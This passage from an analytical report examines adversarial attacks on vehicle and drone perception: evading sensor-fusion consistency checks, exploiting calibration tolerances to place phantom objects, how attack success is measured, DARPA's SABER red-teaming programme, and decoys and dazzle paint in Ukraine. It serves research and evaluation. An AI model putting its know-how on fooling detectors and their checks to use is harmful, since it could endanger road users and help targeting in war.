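Small alignment errors also matter. If the assumed alignment between the camera and LiDAR is off by one degree, a LiDAR box lands about 17 pixels from its proper place in an image with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 180 pixels at 10 metres, so the overlap is still about 0.82. At 40 metres the same car spans 45 pixels and the overlap falls to about 0.44, which fails a threshold of 0.5. At that distance, the boxes of a pedestrian half a metre wide would not overlap at all. Timing errors have a similar effect. If the two recordings are 50 milliseconds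 apart, a car crossing at 10 metres per second moves half a metre between them.

Speed estimates from LiDAR are noisy over short intervals. If each position has a typical error of 20 centimetres, a speed calculated from two scans a tenth of a second apart has a typical error of about 2.8 metres per second. Over a full second, the error falls to about 0.3 metres per second, but a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 17 metres in that time.

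Zhu and colleagues did not test a consistency check, but their frames without an attack allow a rough estimate of how often one would raise false alarms. Before they added the advertising, the LiDAR's model missed the car in 8 percent of frames, while the camera's and the radar's always found it. At ten frames per second, a system that raised an alarm at every such disagreement would give almost one false alarm per second. If it waited for five disagreements in a row, false alarms would occur about once every eight hours if the misses were independent. But they rarely are, because a car that is hard to detect in one frame usually looks much the same in the next.

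The same check would have been nearly useless against the boards. With the advertising in place, the radar never found the car, so the sensors disagreed only in the 6 to 7 percent of frames in which the LiDAR or camera found it, slightly less often than without an attack. With the drones, disagreement rose from 3 or 4 percent of frames to 10 percent, which a vehicle could hardly recognise in the few seconds it takes to reach the car.

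### Attackers who know the check

Published tests of such checks are scarce. Khan and colleagues, who surveyed studies from 2019 to 2025, identify the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. Nagata and colleagues' 2026 system, which compares LiDAR data with data from a vehicle's motion sensors, is an exception, but it protects the vehicle's estimate of its own position, not its detection of other objects.

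The best available figures on attackers who know about a check still come from the FlyTrap study's tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES. Such attackers almost never set off PercepGuard, and they set off VOGUES less often than a harmless umbrella did. Both checks used a single camera, so these rates don't carry over to checks between sensors. An attacker can adjust a pattern to fool several models that use the same image, but fooling a radar as well requires a second signal or an object that also changes the radar echo.

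Checks between sensors must tolerate ordinary measurement errors, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If a system accepts a misalignment of one degree between camera and LiDAR, it also accepts a phantom object whose camera and LiDAR positions are 70 centimetres apart at a distance of 40 metres. Better calibration and synchronisation would improve security as well as accuracy, because the system could apply stricter limits without raising more false alarms.

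## How failures are discovered and measured

Published success rates for these attacks range from almost zero to 100 percent, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some come from tests on altered image files, while others count how often a vehicle failed to stop. Comparing them requires knowing how the researchers found the failure, at what stage they measured it, and how often the same system fails when nobody attacks it.

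### Ways of finding a failure

Researchers with full access to a model usually follow its gradient, which leads them to failures that random testing would almost never find. But a gradient search that finds nothing proves little, because it may have got stuck, as Cao and colleagues' searches against Apollo often did.

A black-box search needs only the system's outputs, but it gets harder as those outputs contain less information. A detector's confidence score shows whether a new pattern is slightly better than the last one, but such small improvements are not visible when a car displays only a speed limit on its dashboard.

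Simulation allows thousands of trials, including crashes, at little cost, but it can reveal only failures whose causes are simulated. Khan and colleagues note that driving simulators such as CARLA are designed mainly for developing self-driving functions and lack built-in support for realistic physical attacks. For example, a simulator would need to model the timing of laser pulses fired at a LiDAR, the spread of the beam and the sensor's internal processing.

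Physical trials include these effects automatically, but they are slow, and researchers can try only a few designs. Tests of commercial products also include the manufacturer's own software, which outsiders usually can't inspect. But such a test may show that a product failed without showing why.

Reviews of errors in the field can uncover problems that no researcher thought to test for. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. That total doesn't show how many crashes involved a perception error or deliberate deception, and it can't be converted to a failure rate without the distance driven. A useful review would need the raw sensor data, including data from drives on which nothing went wrong. Reviews of battlefield reports of decoys would need the same kind of data.

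### From an altered file to a complete system

Experiments on these attacks fall roughly into five steps, each of which includes more of the real world than the one before.

| Step | What the researchers do | What a success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Edit an image, sound recording or point cloud | The model gives a wrong answer for these data | Whether anything outside the computer could produce them |
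| Rendered scene | Simulate an object and what the sensor would record | The failure survives the simulated changes in view and lighting | Whether real materials and sensors behave as simulated |
| Recorded physical object | Make the object, record it, and run the model later | A real object can produce misleading data | Whether the attack works on a sensor in use |
| Live sensor | Attack a sensor while it operates | The attack copes with real timing and movement | Whether later software corrects the error |
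| Complete system | Let a vehicle or drone act on its own data | The attack changes what the system does | Which part failed, and whether other systems would |

The simulation in Khan and colleagues' survey belongs to the first step, since it added a false pedestrian to recorded data, much as *Cross-Modal Phantom* did. They list what the simulation leaves out, including the filters in car cameras that block most infrared light, and state that they do not claim the complete attack is physically feasible. Their conclusion nevertheless presents the result as proof that current checks between sensors are insufficient. The simulation can't support that conclusion, because editing recorded data doesn't show that an attacker could produce both signals.

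Success rates often fall from one testing step to the next. Zhu and colleagues' visible-thermal clothing averaged 99.6 percent in rendered scenes and 71.0 percent when volunteers wore it. But later steps do not always use harder test conditions. Hu and colleagues' thermal patches did better in physical tests than in digital ones, probably because the physical tests used favourable distances.

The earlier steps are still needed even when a complete system is tested. The flights in the FlyTrap study showed that an umbrella could mislead commercial drones, but not whether its pattern had to be adversarial. Answering that requires controls, which are much easier to run in large numbers on a computer.

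### Thresholds and ordinary misses

Here are invented confidence scores from a detector in ten frames of a person in ordinary clothes, and in ten frames of the same person wearing a pattern:

- **Ordinary clothes:** 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45
- **Pattern:** 0.85, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.25, 0.15

The detector misses the person whenever the score is below the threshold.

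| Threshold | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed with the pattern | Ordinary detections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 70% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 80% | 71% |

The pattern's apparent success rate rises from 20 to 80 percent although only the threshold has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before the test, ideally at the value the real system uses, or by reporting results for several thresholds. A higher threshold has the opposite effect on an attack that creates a phantom, making it look weaker. In Khan and colleagues' example scene, the phantom pedestrian had a confidence of 0.74 and a real car had 0.43. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept the phantom and discarded the car.

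The last column of the table corrects for people the detector would have missed anyway:

detections removed = (misses with attack − misses without) / (100% − misses without)

In Zhu and colleagues' physical test, the early-fusion detector missed people in 15.2 percent of cases when they wore ordinary clothes and in 73.5 percent when they wore the computed clothing. The clothing therefore removed

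(73.5 − 15.2) / (100 − 15.2) ≈ 69%

of the detections that would otherwise have occurred. This assumes that the two sets of recordings were equally difficult, for example that people stood at similar distances. The same calculation for all five detectors gives:

| Detector | Missed, ordinary clothes | Missed, random pattern | Detections removed by the 2023 patch | Detections removed by the computed clothing |
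|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 21% | 69% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 17% | 71% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Independent, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 13% | 57% |
| Independent, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 12% | 60% |

The correction matters more for weak attacks than for strong ones. The 2023 patch by Wei and colleagues had a raw success rate of 33.4 percent against the early-fusion detector but removed only 21 percent of the detections.

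### What a random pattern controls for

Testing the detector on ordinary clothes shows how often it fails without an attack, but not why the attack works. Comparing the attack with a random pattern shows whether the computed arrangement matters, if both patterns use the same materials in the same amounts and cover the same area. It is better to test several random patterns, because any one of them may be unusually weak or strong.

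In the physical test, the random clothing used as a control had no measurable effect, but in rendered scenes the materials alone made people harder to detect. The early-fusion detector missed 0.2 percent of simulated people in plain clothing and 15.6 percent of those in a random pattern. A control run in simulation therefore can't replace one in the physical test. The simulated people were also much easier to detect than the real volunteers, whom the same detector often missed even in ordinary clothes.

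### Thousands of frames from five people

Because successive frames of a video resemble each other, Zhu and colleagues' 5,220 image pairs, from 116 videos of five volunteers, are worth far fewer independent trials. A standard formula estimates how many:

effective number = frames / (1 + (frames per video − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video. Zhu and colleagues don't give a value for ρ, so the table shows several possibilities, with 45 frames per video and a success rate of 73.5 percent.

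| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,220 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 967 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.5 | 227 | ±5.7 points |
| 1 | 116 | ±8.0 points |

Even these margins are too narrow, because the calculation treats every image pair as a test of the computed clothing, when the recordings also had to cover the three other conditions. The difference between 15.2 and 73.5 percent is large enough to remain clear with wider margins.

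More frames would not make up for the small number of people. Five volunteers can't represent the full range of body shapes and ways of walking, and if the clothing fits one of them badly, every video of that person is affected. To estimate the uncertainty properly, researchers can recalculate the success rate many times, each time randomly sampling people or whole videos rather than single frames.

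### Cars that remember traffic signs

Tests on commercial cars show that a per-frame rate can differ greatly from the result that matters. An early example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), describes printed signs that consistently misled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. The researchers had no access to the system's inner workings, and they believed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

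The 2019 result was not typical of later tests of commercial sign recognition, which were less favourable to attackers. Researchers at the NDSS security conference in 2025 reported trying published academic attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but this success did not carry over to other systems and functions, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

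The researchers suggest that one major reason may be that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected. Because signs don't move, the car doesn't need to detect them again in every later frame. A tracker following a pedestrian can bridge only a short gap in detection, since the pedestrian may have moved.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder. Suppose the car has 20 chances to read a sign as it approaches, a sticker makes the model miss the sign in 90 percent of frames, and one detection is enough for the car to remember it. If the frames were independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden would be

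0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. If the model reports the false sign in only 10 percent of frames, the chance that the car registers it at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Successive frames are not independent, and this can greatly change how often the sign stays hidden for a whole drive. If the sticker hid the sign in every frame on nine drives out of ten and in none on the tenth, the rate per frame would still be 90 percent, but the sign would stay hidden on 90 percent of drives instead of the 12 percent expected if frames were independent. The figures would also differ for a system that requires several detections before it accepts a sign, so the rate per frame is not enough to predict what the car will do.

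The NDSS researchers developed new success measures that account for this memory and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of their findings contradict earlier claims. For a sign, the natural unit of measurement is one complete drive toward it, scored by whether the car ends up with the right sign in its memory.

### A proper test of transfer between sensor types

Researchers can also use the comparison proposed earlier for printed patterns and thermal cameras with any two sensors. They design an object against sensor A only, finish it, and then record it with sensors A and B simultaneously. They record the controls in the same way and in the same places, with the order randomized so that a change in the weather doesn't affect one version more than the others.

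They then report each sensor's results separately, how often both sensors failed at once, what the fused system detected, and what the vehicle did. The following results are invented and assume 100 separate approaches for each version.

| Version of the object | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Fused system misses | Vehicle fails to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
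| Random pattern | 14 | 24 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Computed against A | 80 | 26 | 22 | 45 | 12 |

Misses on sensor B rise from 10 to 24 with the random pattern and to 26 with the computed design. Most of the effect on B therefore comes from the material or from covering part of the object, and the computed design adds only 2 misses. Without the random pattern for comparison, the rise from 10 to 26 would look like transfer.

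The fused system missed the object in 45 approaches, but both sensors' own models missed it together in only 22, so in at least 23 approaches the fused system failed even though one sensor's own model had found the object. Those failures are successful attacks on fusion, but they are not evidence that the attack transfers between sensor types. The last column shows that the vehicle usually braked in time anyway, for instance because the system detected the object in a later frame.

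With 100 approaches per version, the margin of error on the difference between 24 and 26 misses is about 12 percentage points either way. The test could rule out strong transfer but not weak transfer. To detect a true difference of 2 points reliably, the researchers would need more than 7,000 approaches per version, which is unrealistic for a physical trial. A report of a negative result should therefore state the largest effect that the data allow.

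Existing studies have used parts of this design. The clothing trial used synchronised cameras and both kinds of control, and the 2024 test of boards near a parked car reported results for each sensor separately and fed them into driving software. Both studies tested joint attacks, but researchers could use much the same methods to test an object designed for only one of the sensors.

### What 48 driving studies tested

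Khan and colleagues' survey shows that researchers rarely reach the later steps. Of the 48 peer-reviewed papers kept from an initial 124, Khan's team counted only 15 with real-world tests, and even fewer with such tests under varied conditions.

That count depends on what qualifies as a real-world test. The survey's own table gives real-world conditions, such as the weather or time of day, for more than 15 studies. One of them, Hadad and colleagues' study of radar classifiers, used real-world recordings but carried out the attack afterwards by altering the point clouds. Sorting studies by where the attack took place would be clearer than sorting them by where the data came from.

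Many of the studies use the same few datasets, such as KITTI, which contain little variety in weather, roads or locations. An attack that works on KITTI might fail in heavy rain, or it might become easier because the rain already degrades the sensor's readings. Khan and colleagues also found no study of attacks that degrade perception slowly, for example by gradually corrupting a LiDAR's calibration. A short test would miss such an attack because no single frame looks wrong.

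Khan and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to practical obstacles. Attacking several sensors at once requires precise synchronisation and expensive equipment, and road tests require closed tracks and safety drivers. Few research groups have experts in laser or radar signals as well as machine learning and automotive engineering. Khan and colleagues also blame a widespread assumption that combining sensors is inherently secure. These explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't test them, for instance by asking researchers why they chose their methods.

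The survey deliberately excludes drones and other robots, so its figures don't describe the whole field. It also gives every study equal weight, so a road test with one favourable approach counts as much as one with hundreds of approaches. The total of 15 doesn't show how many studies had proper controls.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. These categories help researchers describe an attack precisely, but they don't grade the evidence for it. Two white-box attacks that hide an object belong in the same category even if one exists only as an edited file and the other has made a vehicle crash.

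### DARPA's tests of military systems

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that concentrated on defending models and produced shared software for evaluating them. A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete military systems.

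DARPA explains the reason for the change on its *SABER* programme page. Researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or in physical settings with far more control than a battlefield allows, and DARPA states that nobody has practically demonstrated them "in operational settings". The tests on commercial cars and drones seem to contradict this only if it is taken literally, because DARPA is writing about deployed military systems. The page is also undated, so it can't rule out later or secret tests.

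SABER uses a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy and attack a system to improve its security. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the team will repeatedly assess autonomous ground and aerial systems in battlefield-like exercises over a 24-month programme. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with programme manager Nathaniel Bastian, gives the schedule: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage to record the lessons. The ground-vehicle stage begins with baseline measurements for both attackers and defenders, so it should be possible to tell whether later attacks have improved.

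Bastian argues that researchers have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the model's development. The programme's rules reflect this. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the work to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect rather than generate text, but accepts attacks on the surrounding system, such as tampering with the software environment in which a model runs. Including these attacks is realistic, but it means that a successful SABER attack would not necessarily reveal a weakness in learned perception, so any published success rate should be broken down by the part of the system that failed.

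Proposals were due in May 2025, so a 24-month programme would still be running in October 2026. DARPA's descriptions cover plans rather than results, so they are good evidence of what the agency considered untested, but not of how its vehicles or drones respond to an attack.

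## What decoys in the war in Ukraine show

Ukraine's drones increasingly carry software that recognises targets, and both armies use decoys against drones of every kind. Published accounts describe what soldiers build and paint under real conditions, but they come from news outlets, officers and manufacturers rather than experiments. They seldom make clear whether a decoy deceived a person or a learned detector, so readers have to infer this from the type of sensor and from who or what decides to attack.

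### Imitation launchers and tanks

Some of the best-described decoys imitate Patriot, an American air defence system that Ukraine uses. Two US air defence officers supporting Ukraine, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a rough likeness is enough to fool the team of analysts watching Russian drone video. Jamming and the danger to expensive drones leave Russian crews with low-resolution video, and from a drone at altitude the decoy looks real. Soldiers stay nearby and move the false radar and launchers around as a real crew would. Real Patriot units strictly limit their radio emissions, so a decoy that emits nothing doesn't stand out.

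Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. If the claims add up to more than seven, some of them must be false. Alexander and Burlison take the discrepancy as proof that the decoys work, but officials can also exaggerate or count one damaged battery twice, so the totals don't show how many false claims resulted from decoys.

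Other decoys also give off heat. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* profiles Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable tanks and rocket launchers. A video released by Russia shows a drone homing in on what the article identifies as one of his inflatable launchers. His designs include a heat source, which according to the article gives them an infrared signature that resembles the real thing "on radar". The mention of radar must be a mistake, because only a thermal camera would register the heat, whether a pilot or a model interprets the image.

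Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones are the clearest current example of decoys designed to fool radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an article for War on the Rocks, describes how Russia sends them along with armed drones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which returns radio waves towards their source, so a drone made of foam or wood produces an echo close to that of an armed drone. Like the American air-launched decoy, they are imitations and not adversarial inputs. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of some swarms.

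An aerial decoy costs less than 10,000 dollars, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand or more. The cost ratio is less favourable for decoys on the ground. Maurin puts high-end inflatable vehicles at 10,000 to 100,000 dollars and a mass-produced attack drone at about 400, excluding its explosive and any special sensor. Even the cheapest of these inflatables would have to attract 25 such drones before the wasted drones matched its cost. It may still be worthwhile if it protects a real vehicle or distracts the enemy from a manoeuvre.

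### Mannequins at false firing positions

In November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in Russian military gear beside roads in occupied territory. The mannequins imitate the mobile teams that defend Russian supply routes against drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). Some stand on pickup trucks with dummy machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories to...* (2026), relaying a report by The Moscow Times.

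The channel's analysts think the mannequins are probably meant to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. This is a guess about Russian intentions, and UNN adds that there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

The decoys could just as plausibly be meant to fool people. 112.ua, citing The Telegraph, describes earlier Russian use of mannequins against first-person-view drones, which a pilot usually steers by video feed. A uniformed mannequin is a classical decoy because it has a soldier's shape and colours, which might lead a pilot to attack it and would probably lead a detector trained on images of soldiers to report it.

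A thermal camera should be harder to fool. Neither Militarnyi nor UNN mentions a heat source, and a mannequin without one would usually be close to the temperature of its surroundings. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that some of the vehicles no longer run, so their engines would be cold too.

### Trucks with zebra stripes

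The mannequins are meant to attract attention, whereas the paint that appeared on Russian trucks some months earlier is apparently meant to prevent recognition. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described social media photographs of Ural and KamAZ trucks with white paint over most of their surfaces, including the wheels. Some had roughly straight stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like pattern.

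The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast ship patterns in 1917 to protect vessels from German submarines. The patterns made it harder to judge a ship's course, speed and range through a periscope, even when the ship was easy to see. Stripes on a truck would instead have to stop a detector from recognising it as a truck.

Ukrainian experts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* argue from this difference that the paint makes almost no sense against machine vision. The difference does make the naval precedent poor evidence that the paint protects trucks, but the stripes could still work in another way.

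Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in an interview with the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the white stripes painted on vehicles push them out of distribution, meaning that they no longer resemble the images on which the classifier was trained. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, explained in the same report that a model learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with a label. If most of the military trucks in its training images were dark green, it may rely on that colour, and white stripes cover much of it. The truck's score may then fall below the threshold for reporting a target, even though its shape hasn't changed.

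Neither Newdick nor RFE/RL reports that anyone used a model to design the stripes. On this evidence they are unusual markings rather than an adversarial input, so their effect may be weaker. In the physical test of visible-thermal clothing, only the computed arrangement of materials hid people, and a random arrangement of the same materials had no measurable effect. The comparison isn't exact, because person detectors learn from people in all sorts of clothes, while military trucks nearly always have the same few colours, so stripes may be more unusual on a truck than on a shirt.

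### Who or what decides to attack

Whether confusing the detector saves the truck depends on the drone. RFE/RL describes how the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks, reportedly attacks. Software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies to it without further steering. Stripes could stop the software from flagging the truck, but they would be much less likely to deceive the operator, since Humphreys himself expects a person to see through the disguise easily. Once the operator has selected the truck, a tracker that follows its appearance from frame to frame may not need to recognise it as a truck, and high-contrast stripes could even make it easier to follow.

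Some experts believe that the Hornet can also find and attack targets without an operator, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a summary from Humphreys's group, the Radionavigation Laboratory, also describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. If so, the stripes would help mainly when an operator relies on software to search a large area or several video feeds.

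Newdick points out that the paint also makes the trucks far more conspicuous to people than ordinary green ones, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes, so they would identify a vehicle as Russian.

Thermal cameras may also limit the paint's effect. Newdick expects infrared sensors to have less trouble with it, especially at longer wavelengths. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express, cited by United24 Media, considers thermal sensors unaffected. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, it adds that an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) is more cautious, because the result depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's thermal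 signature. These reports include no measurements of either factor.

### Repainting against retraining

Humphreys expects any particular design to have a short useful life. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. In the simplest case, the share of time in which a pattern is still unfamiliar to the model is

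unfamiliar share = time needed to retrain / time between new patterns

up to a maximum of 1. If a new pattern appears every eight weeks and retraining takes two, the paint has its full effect a quarter of the time. If retraining takes six months, the model never catches up.

The formula assumes that every new pattern is as unfamiliar to the model as the first. This may overstate the benefit of repainting, because a model that has seen many paint schemes could learn to rely on the truck's shape. Developers can also train on computer-generated scenes instead of waiting for thousands of photographs. Newdick nevertheless considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless series of patterns.

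A detector that ignores colour might find more striped army trucks, but it might also mark more civilian trucks as targets, because the Hornets attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military.

### Tyres on bombers, and a remark that grew

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a think-tank event that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She was talking about the same race between disguise and retraining, and journalists often cite her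 remark as proof that such tricks work.

Moore was arguing that soldiers should be able to label new images and have a model retrained quickly. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. She did not name a country or missile in this passage, or give any test results.

Later accounts went further than Moore's remark. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented it as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose. By June 2026, Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial para engañar a...* (2026) was reporting that senior technology officials at Central Command had confirmed that the tyres had confused the models in Ukrainian cruise missiles. The remark is informed testimony that tyres can cause problems for computer-vision models, but it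 doesn't show that they saved an aircraft.

Russia's purpose is also uncertain, since some observers thought the tyres were physical protection against drones. If they were meant to confuse missiles, those missiles may not have used a learned detector. The War Zone describes seekers that compare an infrared image with a stored library, which doesn't require a neural network. Tyres could affect such a seeker because they have their own temperature. An earlier article in The War Zone suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature, but called their effectiveness unknown.

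Russia has also painted aircraft outlines on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an air power expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, thinks they are probably false targets for drones with simple cameras.

### One object, several signatures

The table lists the effect each object should have on three types of sensor, based on how the sensors work rather than on measurements.

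| Object | Colour camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped truck | Unfamiliar colours | Engine still looks warm | Echo hardly changes |
| Aircraft covered in tyres | Outline broken up | Outline may be broken up | Unclear |
| Aircraft painted on the ground | Right outline from above | Faint outline at most | No aircraft echo |
| Mannequin without a heater | Right shape and clothing | Too cool in most conditions | Probably too weak an echo |
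| Inflatable vehicle with a heater | Right shape and colours | Right heat, if well placed | Weak echo unless it carries a reflector |

A decoy with the right shape, heat and radar echo could mislead all three sensors because it reproduces a separate signature for each. Like the boards that hid a car from camera, LiDAR and radar, it is designed for all the sensors together, so it isn't evidence of transfer between sensor types. Its advantage over a computed pattern is that it should still work if the model changes, as long as the new model relies on the same signatures.

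Imitating more signatures also creates more chances for a mistake. An inflatable tank that is warm all over might pass in a colour image but look wrong in a thermal one. The War Zone reports that David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable fighter, and that a decoy has to mimic the real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

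### What the footage leaves out

Most of the public evidence on these decoys is video, and armies choose what to publish. Suppose a drone unit comes across 100 decoys, recognises 90 and attacks 10. Only the attacks produce dramatic footage, so every published video shows a decoy that worked, although nine in ten failed. (A decoy that the enemy recognises may still have cost them some time.)

For striped trucks, the bias is reversed. There may be a video of a burning striped truck if the paint fails, but if it works, the drone flies past and there is no strike to film. A collection of such videos would contain only failures, however often the paint worked.

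Strike counts can't show whether the paint works without the number of trips. According to The Telegraph, as relayed by Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That would be 13 percent of trips if the vehicles made 1,000 that month, but less than 1 percent if they made 20,000. Even a sharp fall in strikes after the paint appeared could mean only that fewer trucks were on the road.

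The evidence lacks a comparison group of unpainted trucks that drove the same roads in the same weeks, under the same drones. Even that comparison could mislead if commanders painted the trucks that took the most dangerous routes, so a controlled test would assign the paint at random.

The US-based Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that Russian sources began posting AI-altered videos of flag raisings on a large scale in June 2026, to claim territory that Russian forces had not seized. Although these videos don't concern decoys, they are a reason to check any battlefield clip before treating it as data.

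Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in their success. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from the command post, pretending to be in a trench and in need of help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three people coming out of a bunker to check the trench. Maurin saw this human reaction himself, but his article is unusually open about the lack of similar evidence for automated classifiers. He calls the effect on them "my proposal, not an observed result", because outsiders can't observe the classifiers' outputs.

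The developers who run the detectors may have the relevant records, including images of striped trucks that the software failed to flag. When RFE/RL asked about the paint, Brave1's spokesman said Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics.
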